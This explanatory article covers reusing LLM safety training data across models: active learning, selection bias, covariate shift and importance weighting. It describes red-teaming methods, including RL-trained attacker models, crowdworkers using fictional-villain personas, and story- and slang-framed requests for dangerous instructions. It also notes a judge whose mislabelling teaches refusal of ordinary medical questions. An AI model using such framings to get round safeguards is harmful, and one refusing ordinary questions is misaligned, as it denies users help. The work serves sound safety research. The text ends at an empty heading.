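# Reusing safety training data across models: sampling bias, covariate shift and shared blind spots

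## What is reused when safety data pass from one model to another

Safety training data are the examples developers use to make a language model refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A typical item pairs a request with the response the developer wants, and it may include a label that marks the request as harmful or ranks one response above another. Developers train on these items during safety fine-tuning, after the model has learned language and general knowledge from a much larger body of text. A model is often used to collect the items. It may pick examples for people to label, or people or programs may attack it and keep the requests that drew a harmful answer. Both methods concentrate the dataset on that model's weaknesses, and developers then use the dataset to train another model.

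Safety data are reused mostly because labels made by hand are expensive. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) point out in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* that people therefore tend to keep using labels long after they have replaced the model that guided the labelling. Harmful content is also often rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), a study from the image-sharing platform Pinterest, addresses both problems by using a model to steer the sampling towards content that many people see or that looks risky.

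Reusing safety data is common. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use datasets of attacks on language models, and ten of them reused existing ones. Some had found little else available when they started. One chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which allowed a fair comparison. *ReSI* (2026), a method that attacks a model in rounds and uses the results to search for a better training recipe, takes its first requests from WildJailbreak, a public dataset from 2024. Some projects plan to change models. Van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, mention projects where the final model takes too much computation to retrain at every step, so a smaller model selects the examples to label, and projects that choose the final model only after labelling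 is finished.

### How a model comes to shape a dataset

In active learning, people label data in rounds, and a model chooses which examples they label next. The simplest version, uncertainty sampling, selects the examples the model is least sure about, which are those closest to its decision boundary. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a summary by the blogger joejoe1313 (2025), describes a more elaborate version from Google. A language model first roughly labels a large pool of examples. Clustering then finds the regions where positive and negative labels overlap, and experts label examples only from those regions. The developers fine-tune the model on the experts' labels and repeat the process.

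Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model behave harmfully. The developer Reflection did this in repeated rounds, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In each round, it trained a model, generated prompts to make it comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones (over-refusal), and added the prompts that worked to the training data for the next round. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers did the search by hand, talking an assistant into bad behaviour and marking the more harmful of two replies at each turn.

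The terminology is inconsistent because several research communities developed it separately. Lowell and colleagues call the model that guides data collection the acquisition model. Other papers call it the selector or source model, or the victim model when it guides collection by failing under attack. A different model later trained on the data is the successor model, also called the consumer or transfer model. "Target" can mean either the acquisition model or the successor model. In automated red-teaming, an attacker model, itself a language model, writes the test prompts. The judge, which may be a person, a small classifier or another language model, decides whether a response is harmful. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, uses a classifier called WildGuard for its safety tests.

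When collectors keep only successful attacks, the judge's labels determine what enters the dataset. One practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues took conversations from existing datasets, ran a moderation tool over them to find attacks, and kept only the prompts whose responses the safety classifier Llama Guard marked as harmful. A prompt could be dropped because the model had handled it well or because Llama Guard had failed to recognise a bad answer, and nobody can tell which from the finished dataset.

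### Prompts, responses and labels

Reusing a dataset can mean reusing its prompts, its responses, or its labels and preferences. The prompts are the inputs, and the responses are the texts that the successor learns to produce or avoid. The labels and preferences are judgments, such as that a request is harmful, that an attack worked, or that one response is better than another. Developers often separate these parts and recombine them.

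Two reports on the Nemotron 3 family of models describe reusing prompts while changing the rest of the data. For safety fine-tuning, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) pairs prompts with safe responses. For the reward model, a separate model that scores responses during later training, the developers reused the same underlying datasets but generated new responses and added preferences. For a harmful prompt, the safe response was "chosen" and an unsafe response "rejected". For a safe prompt, the rejected response was an over-refusal deliberately produced with a refusal template. The main advance of *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) over Nano in this area is an explicit policy for how the model should respond. A developer who changes that policy may have to discard old responses but can still use the prompts.

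Responses can also be reused without their prompts. WildJailbreak contains plainly worded harmful requests and adversarial versions that disguise such requests. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) describes how the dataset's makers paired each adversarial prompt with the refusal from its plain counterpart, which produced 82,728 items. This works because a refusal of the plain request is usually acceptable for the disguised one too. It would work less well for a response that should discuss the details of the prompt.

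Any of these parts can fail while the others are fine. The prompts, for example, can be a poor choice for a new model even when their labels stay the same. Lowell and colleagues simulated active learning on benchmark datasets whose labels already existed, so changing the model did not change any labels. Some successor models still did worse when trained on inputs that another model had selected than when trained on random ones. In one case, a neural network that classified sentences from film reviews reached 65.1% accuracy when trained on examples selected with a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, and 67.2% when trained on a random sample.

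Reused red-team prompts may also be of little use because the successor already answers them safely. Before reinforcement learning (training by reward), Reflection removed the tasks that its own fine-tuned model already handled reliably, so that training could focus on the rest. Which tasks remain depends on the model, so a list of tasks that one model does not yet handle reliably may consist largely of tasks that another already does.

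Labels fail differently, because they reflect someone's definition of harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that practitioners who build on an existing dataset often inherit its categories along with its prompts. One practitioner removed 100 copyright-related prompts from HarmBench, a widely used set of test cases, because the labels did not match his understanding of a copyright violation. Another could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis counted as harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the one where he did his research.

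Whether a label can be reused also depends on what it describes. "This request is harmful" is correct or incorrect regardless of which model receives the request, but "this attack succeeded" describes what one model did on one occasion, so anyone who wants to know whether the attack works on a successor has to run it again.

### When selected data count as reusable

Even if every reused part stays the same, the result can change with the model. In early versions of Beam, Reflection kept the training data and recipe fixed and increased the size of the model under safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters. The over-refusal rate fell by 48.7% in relative terms, and the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. Reusability therefore cannot be a property of a dataset alone and has to be judged for a particular successor model, against a baseline.

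The standard definition comes from Katrin Tomanek's work of 2010 on active learning, and van Tulder and Loog restate it. Write $D_A$ for the data selected with acquisition model $A$, $D_{\text{rand}}$ for a random sample of the same size, and $\text{perf}(S, D)$ for the score of successor $S$ on a held-out test set after training on $D$. The selected data are reusable by $S$ if

$$E[\text{perf}(S, D_A)] > E[\text{perf}(S, D_{\text{rand}})].$$

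The $E$ stands for an average over many runs. Van Tulder and Loog add it because the result of a single run depends on the starting point and on which examples were drawn, so beating a random sample once could be luck.

The definition requires only that the successor do better when trained on the reused data than on a random sample. It need not do as well as it would with data selected for its own needs. Van Tulder and Loog defend this threshold on practical grounds, arguing that if selected data do worse than random data, it would have been better not to use active learning.

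For safety data, the score on both sides of the inequality has to cover two faults, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. Reducing one fault can increase the other. During reinforcement learning, Beam's safety model became 8.3% better, in relative terms, at refusing harmful requests and 10.5% worse at answering harmless ones. A dataset could easily count as reusable on the first measure and not on the second.

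Choosing the random sample is the harder part, because the result depends on which population the sample comes from. If the population is everything users ask, a thousand random requests may include only a handful of harmful ones, and almost any collection of attacks will look very effective by comparison. A stricter baseline draws at random from a pool of harmful or borderline prompts. *DataRx* (2026) reports a similar test. Mixing randomly drawn examples from public safety datasets into other training data gave highly inconsistent results across three models and several datasets, whereas hard examples lowered the success rate of attacks more than easy ones did on all three models. Selection within such a pool can therefore help. But the pool is not neutral either, because earlier collectors chose its contents using their own models and judges.

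A full test of reuse compares four versions of the successor: one with no added data, one with a random sample, one with data selected by another model, and one with data the successor selected itself. In the invented example below, each added dataset contains 1,000 prompts, and the score is the defence rate, the share of test prompts for which the judge calls none of the model's responses harmful.

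| | No added data | Random sample | Selected with another model | Selected with the successor itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence rate (invented) | 60% | 82% | 75% | 86% |

The borrowed data raise the defence rate by 15 points, and a paper that included only the first and third columns could correctly report a large improvement. But the borrowed data are 7 points worse than a random sample of the same size, so under Tomanek's definition they are not reusable by this successor. This comparison is valid only if all the added datasets have responses from the same source and labels from the same judge. Otherwise the 7-point difference might come from better-written refusals rather than the choice of prompts.

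A developer who already has the borrowed dataset and no budget for another should look at the first column, where 75 is better than 60, provided over-refusal hasn't risen to match. A developer who is about to pay for labels should look at the second. Published studies often make the first comparison. *TRIDENT* (2025), for example, presents a synthetic red-team dataset and reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on it, or on any of six existing datasets, made the model significantly safer than the same model without safety training. This is a useful comparison between having safety data and having none, but it does not establish that the prompts were chosen better than at random.

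The last column distinguishes a successor that cannot learn the task from one that got the wrong examples. *General Reusability*, by Hahn, Huseljic and colleagues, demonstrates the difference with a toy problem in which models learn to tell apart two interlocking crescents of points. The model that had chosen the labelled points separated the crescents almost perfectly. Others, with slightly different layer sizes and training settings, did significantly worse on the same points, although they performed well when they chose their own. Even small differences between models can therefore make the points one model chooses less useful for training another.

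It is tempting to treat the last column as a ceiling. Tomanek and Morik, in *Inspecting Sample Reusability for Active Learning* (2011), found that it isn't one: training a model on its own selection was not always the best choice. This causes trouble for their own measure of reusability, which Hahn and colleagues restate as

$$\text{REU} = \frac{\text{perf}(S, D_A) - \text{perf}(S, D_{\text{rand}})}{\text{perf}(S, D_S) - \text{perf}(S, D_{\text{rand}})} - 1,$$

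where $D_S$ is the data the successor selected for itself. (The original takes the area under the learning curve as the score; a single final score is enough here.) Normally 0 means that the borrowed data are as good as the successor's own, and −1 that they are no better than random. The invented row gives $(75-82)/(86-82) - 1 = -2.75$, which is suitably bad. Now suppose that the successor's own selection had reached only 81%, one point below random. The formula gives $(-7)/(-1) - 1 = 6$, apparently a triumph, for exactly the same borrowed data. Hahn and colleagues drop the denominator, partly because values below −1 are hard to interpret and partly because it would require a separate round of active learning for every successor. What remains is the difference from the random sample: −7 points in both cases.

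## How a model's choices skew the data collected with it

Training on selected data can work less well than training on a random sample because the acquisition model changes how common each kind of example is in the dataset. This is easiest to see in active learning, where the model chooses from existing examples.

### One round of active learning

Suppose a team is training a classifier to flag harmful requests. It has 100,000 unlabelled user messages and can label only 1,500 of them. The team could use uncertainty sampling, which Dasgupta outlines in *Two faces of active learning*. It would first label a few messages picked at random and train a classifier on them. In each later round, the classifier would score the remaining messages, and the team would label those closest to the decision boundary and retrain. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić,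 Jukić and colleagues (2023) labelled 50 texts per round in their simulations and stopped at 1,500.

Only the first batch resembles the pool. If the team starts with 50 random messages and stops at 1,500, the classifier will have chosen 1,450 of them.

Write $p(x)$ for how common an example $x$ is in the pool and $s(x)$ for the chance that the acquisition model selects it. The selected examples then follow the density

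$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,s(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,s(x).$$

Dividing by $Z$ only makes the frequencies add up to 1. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of the messages are plainly worded and 10% are disguised, and that the classifier selects 1% of the plain ones and 20% of the disguised ones. Multiplying each share by its selection rate gives 0.009 and 0.02, so $Z$ is 0.029, and disguised messages make up 69% of the labelled data, compared with 10% of the pool.

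Because the frequencies must add up to 1, oversampling one kind of message means undersampling another. Van Tulder and Loog conclude from this that no active learning strategy can suit every successor, because every strategy undersamples some areas, and a model that depends on those areas will learn more from a random sample. Importance weights can restore the proportions afterwards, but only where $s(x)$ is above zero.

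In practice $s(x)$ also changes from round to round, because the team keeps retraining the classifier. Under a rule that always takes the 50 messages nearest the boundary, a given message is either in the batch or not, so $s(x)$ is a chance only when averaged over many possible starting samples. A second team with the same pool and the same type of classifier, but a different first 50 messages, could collect a rather different dataset. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008) instead flip a biased coin for each example, so the collector always knows $s(x)$.

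### Rules for choosing examples

Entropy sampling selects the examples for which the model's predicted probabilities are most evenly spread. The entropy of a prediction is

$$H(x) = -\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\log_2 P(y \mid x).$$

A prediction split evenly between "harmful" and "harmless" has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90:10 split has 0.47 bits and a 99:1 split has 0.08. If one message has high entropy, similar messages usually do too. Jelenić and colleagues suspect that this makes entropy sampling pick groups of similar examples from a few parts of the decision boundary, especially in early rounds.

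Query by committee trains several models on the labels collected so far and selects the examples on which they disagree. Dasgupta describes a related but more cautious method that keeps, in principle, every classifier still consistent with the labels and requests a label whenever any of them disagree. In Beygelzimer and colleagues' method, the chance of selecting an example rises with the spread of the remaining classifiers' predictions.

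BADGE selects examples to label based on both uncertainty and diversity. For each unlabelled example, it computes how training on the model's best guess as the label would change the last layer of the network. Uncertain examples produce large changes, and BADGE picks a batch whose changes are large and different from one another. The batch should therefore cover the whole decision boundary rather than one stretch of it.

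Selecting data near the decision boundary can hurt the model that does the selecting, even if that model starts with a good boundary. Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang proved this for logistic regression, a simple and widely used classifier. When the data have many dimensions, random sampling can beat selection near the boundary, even if the labels contain no errors and the selection uses the best possible boundary. The effect is stronger when the two classes lie close together.

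### The missed cluster

A poor initial sample can still cause lasting errors. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) shows this with examples in four groups along a line.

| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 45% | Negative |
| Inner left | 5% | Positive |
| Inner right | 5% | Negative in its left half, positive in its right half |
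| Far right | 45% | Positive |

The classifier can make only one cut. It labels everything to the right of the cut positive and everything to the left negative.

Active learning begins with a few random labels, which may well all come from the two large groups. With ten labels, the chance of this is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If they do, the classifier places its cut between the large groups, which in this layout is inside the inner-right group. The unlabelled examples closest to the cut are also in that group, so the next label and every later one come from there. These labels are negative on the left and positive on the right, and the cut settles in the middle of the group.

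The procedure never requests labels for the inner-left group, because that group lies well to the left of the cut and the classifier confidently classifies all of it as negative. The final error rate is 5%. A cut between the far-left and inner-left groups would have misclassified only half of the inner-right group, an error rate of 2.5%, but the procedure does not find it even with unlimited labels.

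Any sensible successor trained on the same data would repeat the 5% error, even if it could make unlimited cuts and so could in principle label all four groups perfectly. The dataset contains nothing from the inner-left group, and the nearest labelled examples on both sides are negative, so the successor would label that group negative too. A random sample of 1,000 would have contained about 50 examples from the missing group, enough for the successor to learn the correct label.

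Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse in many dimensions, where there are more places than on a line for a group to go unnoticed. In the harmful-request classifier, the missing group might be requests that are written in a slang the opening sample happened not to include and that the classifier mistakes for harmless chat.

Selection by disagreement can avoid the trap. Dasgupta notes that after the opening labels, every cut between the two large groups is still possible. Some of these cuts make the inner-left group positive and others make it negative, so its examples qualify for labelling. This works because the rule considers all the remaining cuts. A committee of five similar models could miss the group because all five could put the cut in nearly the same place.

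Dasgupta and Hsu propose a different repair. They cluster the pool first, label random examples from each cluster, and split a cluster further when its labels are mixed. This avoids overlooking a group just because a classifier is confident about it, but it still skews the sample if it favours mixed clusters. If one cluster has 5% minority labels and another of equal size has 50%, the adaptive version takes ten times as many labels from the second. If the second cluster can't be split into purer ones but the first splits cleanly, most of the labels are wasted and random sampling does better. Requests that labellers will never agree on could use up a safety budget in the same way.

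### Red-teaming as selection

In red-teaming, the attacker writes prompts rather than drawing them from a fixed pool. The prompts it ends up with are still a selection from all those it could have written, and the acquisition model's failures determine which ones.

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, set out the usual automated procedure, in which the judge scores each of the acquisition model's responses by the probability that it is harmful. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for high scores and penalises it for moving too far from $p_{\text{ref}}$, the distribution of prompts that a reference language model would write without this training. The penalty keeps the prompts readable. If the training worked perfectly, the attacker would produce prompts according to

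$$q(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $r(x)$ is the judge's expected score for the acquisition model's response to $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This has the same form as the density in active learning. The reference distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$ replaces the pool, and the exponential replaces the chance of selection. One could get the same result, very slowly, by drawing prompts from $p_{\text{ref}}$ and keeping each with probability $\exp((r(x)-1)/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yun and colleagues used, this procedure would keep 37% of the prompts that score 0.9 and 0.012% of those that score 0.1. The ratio between the two is

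$$\frac{e^{0.9/0.1}}{e^{0.1/0.1}} = e^{8} \approx 2{,}980.$$

Suppose there are only two kinds of prompt, equally common under $p_{\text{ref}}$. Story prompts ask for dangerous instructions as part of a story, and slang prompts ask for them in slang. The acquisition model is weak against story prompts and strong against slang prompts, and the opposite is true of the successor. The table gives the expected make-up of a dataset of 1,024 prompts.

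| | Story prompts | Slang prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score on the acquisition model (invented) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Judge's score on the successor (invented) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Number in a random sample from $p_{\text{ref}}$ | 512 | 512 |
| Number after attacking the acquisition model | 1,023.7 | 0.3 |
| Number after attacking the successor | 0.3 | 1,023.7 |

The borrowed dataset consists almost entirely of attacks that the successor already resists. About seven in ten datasets collected this way would contain no slang prompts, although the successor needs training on slang. A random sample would have included 512 slang prompts.

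Few pairs of real models have exactly opposite weaknesses, but the data has gaps wherever the successor fails and the acquisition model doesn't. If the successor were weak against both story and slang prompts, for example, the story prompts would be useful, but the slang prompts would still be missing.

The size of the skew depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the ratio of 2,980 falls to 2.2. The skew also depends on how the attacker's reward uses the score. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) averages the logarithm of the score instead of the score itself. If every response to a given prompt scores the same, its formula at $\beta = 0.1$ gives a ratio of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. No attacker reproduces such ratios exactly, but they indicate how strongly the training favours attacks that already work.

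The reference distribution also skews the data, because it describes what a language model would write, which may be far from what users ask. Yun and colleagues limited the attacker's prompts to between 5 and 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the dataset cannot include long conversations that lead gradually to a harmful request, however badly a model would handle them.

The judge's mistakes enter the data through $r(x)$. Yun and colleagues include a question about the treatment of choice for tetanus patients in their list of sample attacks. The judge, Llama Guard 2, had placed the response under "specialized advice". Their procedure pairs each collected prompt with a refusal for safety fine-tuning, so a successor trained on many such items will learn to refuse ordinary medical questions.

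### Attackers that repeat themselves

The ideal distribution of attack prompts would include every kind that scores highly. In practice, trained attackers often find one kind and keep producing it, because repeating a success earns a more certain reward than trying something new.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, an attacker trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, ended up writing almost the same prompt every time. That prompt drew a harmful response from the target, a small Gemma model, 98.45% of the time. It never worked on nine of ten other models, but it worked 90.81% of the time on the tenth, a Mistral model. A dataset with a thousand copies of that prompt would cover only one weakness, which most of the other models did not have.

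An attacker trained for variety can still write many prompts on the same topic. Yun and colleagues print six prompts from an attacker with a bonus for novelty, and all six are about vulnerabilities in networks or network services. Six more, from a method designed to sample many kinds of attack, are all about how to find out where someone is or lives. The usual measure of diversity, which compares numerical representations of the texts, can rate such prompts as quite varied because their wording differs. Yun and colleagues therefore add a measure that amounts to the chance that two randomly chosen prompts fall into different categories, using Llama Guard's 11 categories of harm and a twelfth for harmless prompts.

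Luck can also affect what kind of prompt an attacker finds, or whether it finds any. Yun and colleagues ran the attacker with the novelty bonus three times against Gemma 3 4B. The model resisted 33.3% of the attacks on average, with a standard deviation of 47.1 percentage points. Three percentages can vary that much only if nearly all attacks succeeded in two runs and nearly all failed in the third. A dataset from a single run would therefore have made the model look either almost completely vulnerable or almost completely resistant.

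The Active Attacks method fine-tunes the acquisition model at intervals to refuse the prompts found so far. This lowers $r(x)$ where the attacker has already succeeded, which pushes the attacker to search elsewhere. In one experiment, it reached 6 of the 11 categories. The resulting dataset is broader because it reflects the weaknesses of several successive versions of the acquisition model, but all of these versions descend from the same original model.

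Human red-teamers have similar reasons to repeat themselves. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers could see at every turn of the conversation which approaches worked. Someone who finds that the assistant will say almost anything in the voice of a fictional villain can save a lot of effort by using the villain again. Suppose 20 people write 50 prompts each, and each finds a reliable trick in the first ten attempts and uses it for the other 40. Then 800 of the 1,000 prompts are variations on at most 20 tricks, all of which work on the same assistant. These figures are invented, and the argument rests on incentives. Yun and colleagues say only that manual red-teaming has covered a limited set of failures.

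### Which labels survive a change of model

Covariate shift is a mismatch between training data and later use in which the inputs occur with different frequencies but the correct label for each input, or the probability of each label if people disagree, stays the same. In symbols, the training data follow $q(x)P(y \mid x)$ and the data in use follow $p_{\text{use}}(x)P(y \mid x)$.

Labels that describe a text, such as "this request is harmful", fit this definition as long as the policy on harm stays the same. In active learning, the model chooses examples before anyone has seen their labels, so its choices cannot distort $P(y \mid x)$, but deleting examples after labelling can. For example, if half of all labellers consider a borderline request harmful and the collector keeps only items marked harmful, every copy of that request in the dataset will be labelled harmful.

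Covariate shift can be harmless. A flexible successor with plenty of correct labels in every region can learn the right answers even if some regions have far more labels than others. The four groups on the line show two cases where the shift does matter. If a classifier has a single cut, it can only reduce errors in one group by making more in another, and the skewed counts put the cut in the wrong place. A classifier with many cuts avoids this tradeoff, but it still cannot learn about a group that has no labels.

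Labels that describe an outcome do not fit the definition. Write $h(x,y)$ for the judge's score of a particular prompt $x$ and response $y$, and $M(y \mid x)$ for the probability that model $M$ gives that response. The prompt's expected score on that model is

$$r_M(x) = \sum_y M(y \mid x)\,h(x,y).$$

The score $h$ depends only on a fixed pair of texts, so it can be reused with any model. But $M(y \mid x)$, and therefore $r_M(x)$, changes with the model. In the worked example, the label "this prompt elicits harm" is correct for story prompts nine times out of ten on the acquisition model and once in ten on the successor. If a developer used these labels to train a filter that predicts which prompts will get past the successor, giving slang prompts more weight wouldn't fix the labels on the story prompts, which would still describe the acquisition model.

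Lee and colleagues replaced the outcome labels when they moved an attacker from one Gemma model to other Gemma and Llama models. They rescored the prompts stored during the original search with each new target, kept those that passed the threshold, and retrained the attacker on them. The retrained attackers succeeded against the new targets more often than the unchanged original did, and the team avoided repeating the most compute-intensive part of the training.

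Many developers discard the outcome labels and pair each prompt with a refusal. Refusing a harmful request is suitable for any model under the same policy, so the remaining mismatch is covariate shift. But the old outcomes still determined which prompts are in the dataset. Lee and colleagues could recover some of what this selection removes because they had stored every prompt the attacker tried, including those that failed on the first model. A slang prompt stored this way would get a high score when tested on the successor. If the collector published only the successful attacks, someone would have to find the slang prompts again.

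## Why weighting removes the bias but does not guarantee reuse

A collector who knows how likely the acquisition model was to select each example can restore the original proportions afterwards. Selection multiplies the frequency of an example $x$ by $s(x)$, so counting that example $1/s(x)$ times cancels the effect:

$$p(x)\,s(x)\cdot\frac{1}{s(x)} = p(x).$$

The factor $1/s(x)$ is the importance weight. The invented classifier from the previous section selected 1% of plainly worded messages and 20% of disguised ones. From a pool of 9,000 plain and 1,000 disguised messages, it would select about 90 plain and 200 disguised. Each plain message gets a weight of 100 and each disguised one a weight of 5, so the weighted counts return to 9,000 and 1,000. During training, a mistake on a plain message counts 20 times as much as a mistake on a disguised one.

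For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Beygelzimer and colleagues kept each example with a probability proportional to its weight and dropped the rest. In the example, that means keeping all 90 plain messages and one in 20 of the disguised ones, which leaves about 100 examples in the right proportions and discards 190 labels. Weighting keeps all 290, but even when the weights are exactly right, they estimate an average over the pool only about as precisely as 110 random examples would, by a standard approximation from survey statistics.

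### A coin toss with known odds

The weights are exact only if the collector knows $s(x)$. Importance-weighted active learning ensures this by having the learner calculate each example's selection probability, using the example and everything seen so far. The learner considers examples one at a time and requests each label at random with the calculated probability. If it requests the label, it stores the example with its weight. At each step it can retrain on the weighted examples collected so far.

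After $T$ examples, the weighted estimate of the loss of a classifier $f$ is

$$L_T(f) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Q_t}{s_t}\,\ell\big(f(x_t),y_t\big),$$

where $s_t$ is the selection probability of example $t$, $Q_t$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Since $Q_t$ equals 1 with probability $s_t$, the fraction $Q_t/s_t$ averages 1, and $L_T(f)$ averages the true loss $L(f)$ over the whole population. It does no harm that $s_t$ depends on earlier labels, because the learner fixes it before flipping the coin. But the coin must not depend on the label of the example itself, which the learner has not seen yet.

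The argument fails if $s_t$ is zero for some kind of example. Its coin never comes up heads, so its loss is missing from the sum in every run, and no weight on the other examples can put it back. A probability that is merely very small causes trouble too. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if every $s_t$ is at least $s_{\min}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $f$ in a finite class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

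$$|L_T(f)-L(f)| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}}{s_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}|+\ln(2/\delta)}{T}}.$$

Halving $s_{\min}$ doubles the margin of error, and restoring the old margin takes four times as many examples. This is a worst case, and the experiments went much better. On the adult census dataset, the method reached an error rate of 14.1% with 40% of the labels, compared with 14.5% for ordinary training on all of them. On a letter-recognition dataset, it used 75% of the labels and did slightly worse than ordinary training, with an error rate of 13.8% against 13.0%.

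These results say little about reuse, though. Ten decision trees guided the selection, and the final classifier was a decision tree as well.

### The claim that weighted data can be reused

A follow-up paper, *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010), makes the claim about reuse explicit. It argues that if a learner requests labels only where its remaining candidate classifiers disagree, the data are biased and cannot be freely reused with another algorithm or class of classifiers. The paper's weighted sample gives unbiased estimates of the error of any classifier $f$, including classifiers that the acquisition model could never have produced. The proof supports this because it does not depend on where $f$ came from.

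In their blog post *The End of the Beginning of Active Learning*, Hsu and Langford list compatibility "even with changing learning algorithms" among the method's advantages. A reply below the post goes further, stating that the weighted data can be reused to start learning again with a different class of predictors.

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many runs, but a developer has only one dataset of limited size. The 2010 selection rule protects the acquisition model against bad luck in that dataset, and how it does so explains why other models do not get the same protection.

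For each new example, the rule takes the classifier with the lowest weighted error so far and the best classifier that would give this example the opposite label. Call the difference between their errors $G$. If $G$ is small, the existing labels hardly settle the question, and the learner always requests the new label. Otherwise the probability is roughly

$$s = \min\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{1}{G^2}+\frac{1}{G}\right)\frac{C\ln k}{k-1}\right\},$$

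where $k$ is the example's position in the stream and $C$ controls how many labels the learner requests overall. With $C=0.1$, the 1,001st example has a 7.6% chance of selection if $G$ is 10 percentage points and a 1% chance if $G$ is 30 points.

The rule therefore gives low selection probabilities to examples on which all the serious candidates agree. When the learner compares two such candidates, a heavily weighted example adds the same amount to both errors, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The proof shows that, with high probability, the rule gives at least a 50% chance of selection to any example on which the learner's classifier and the best one in its class disagree, so the weights that matter to the learner are at most 2. A successor of a different type may have candidates that disagree on exactly the examples where the acquisition model's candidates agreed. Its comparisons then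 depend on the examples that were least likely to be labeled and have the largest weights.

### Four clusters on a line

Van Tulder and Loog accept that the weighted estimates are unbiased, but they object that weighting only changes how much each selected example counts. It adds no examples, so a region with few labels still has few after weighting. They illustrate this with four clusters on a line, labelled positive, negative, positive and negative from left to right. The two middle clusters are large, and each outer cluster contains 1% of the data. The acquisition model is linear, so it can make only one cut. Its best cut lies between the large clusters and misclassifies both small ones, giving a 2% error rate. A more flexible successor can classify all four correctly.

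To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose there are 10,000 candidates, so each outer cluster has 100, and the budget allows about 1,000 labels. Random selection selects each candidate with probability $s=0.1$, so it labels about 10 examples from the left-hand cluster. The active learner concentrates on the middle and has $s=0.01$ in the outer clusters, so it labels about one example in each and gives it a weight of 100.

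| Labels from the left-hand cluster | Share of runs | Cluster's size after weighting (correct: 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 100 |
| 2 | 18% | 200 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 300 or more |

The average of the last column is 100, which matches the theory. But the cluster is missing in 37% of runs ($0.99^{100}$), and at least one of the two outer clusters is missing in 60% of runs. With random selection, a given cluster would be missing in about one in 38,000 runs.

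None of this hurts the acquisition model. It gets the outer clusters wrong whatever labels come from them, and no plausible weight there would justify moving the cut through a large cluster. The successor loses one percentage point of accuracy for each outer cluster with no labelled examples, assuming it extends the label of the neighbouring large cluster. Even when a run includes one labelled example from an outer cluster, that example can represent the other 99 only if they are all alike. If 30 of them had the opposite label, the successor could not learn which ones, and a weight of 100 would only increase its confidence in a single answer.

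In van Tulder and Loog's experiment on this layout, a support vector machine that could draw curved boundaries did worse when trained on data selected by a linear model than on random data. The gap was widest for small samples. With enough labels it can reverse, because even the neglected clusters then have sufficient examples and the extra labels in the middle start to help.

### When one weight is too heavy

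Weighting can also cause problems of its own. To show this, van Tulder and Loog surrounded two dense clusters with a sparse circle of outliers, each with the opposite label to its nearest cluster. A linear model again selected the examples. The successor used quadratic discriminant analysis, which derives a curved boundary from the estimated centre and spread of each class.

| Candidates offered | Error with weighted active data | Error with random data |
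|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0597 | 0.0608 |
| 500 | 0.0424 | 0.0284 |
| 10,000 | 0.0208 | 0.0163 |

At 500 candidates, the successor made about 50% more errors with the weighted data, and at 10,000 it still made 27% more. In many runs, a single heavily weighted outlier had skewed the classifier. The estimated spread depends on squared distances from the centre, so a distant point that counts many times can distort it badly. A random sample might include the same outlier, but it would count only once.

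The researchers had to tune the density of the circle to get this result, and it did not appear with two linear successors. The result alone shows only that heavy weights can hurt. But something similar may have happened on real data, where the researchers tested six types of successor on four public datasets, always with a linear acquisition model, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

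On a dataset of Arabic handwriting, one successor did better with the weighted selection than with random data, and another did about equally well with either. Uncertainty sampling was much worse than random for both. On a mushroom dataset, the weighted selection roughly matched random sampling in a case where uncertainty sampling did far worse, perhaps because uncertainty sampling had missed whole clusters. But on simulated lung-cancer data, the weighted selection sometimes did worse than random sampling, and several successors improved when the researchers kept the selected examples but set every weight to 1. Dropping the weights does not always help, since on the handwriting data the unweighted version failed where the weighted one worked.

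In practice, weighting seems to make reuse safer than plain uncertainty sampling does, mostly because every region of the input space keeps some chance of being sampled. But developers cannot use weighting to predict whether a particular successor model will gain or lose from reusing the data.

### What a guarantee would require

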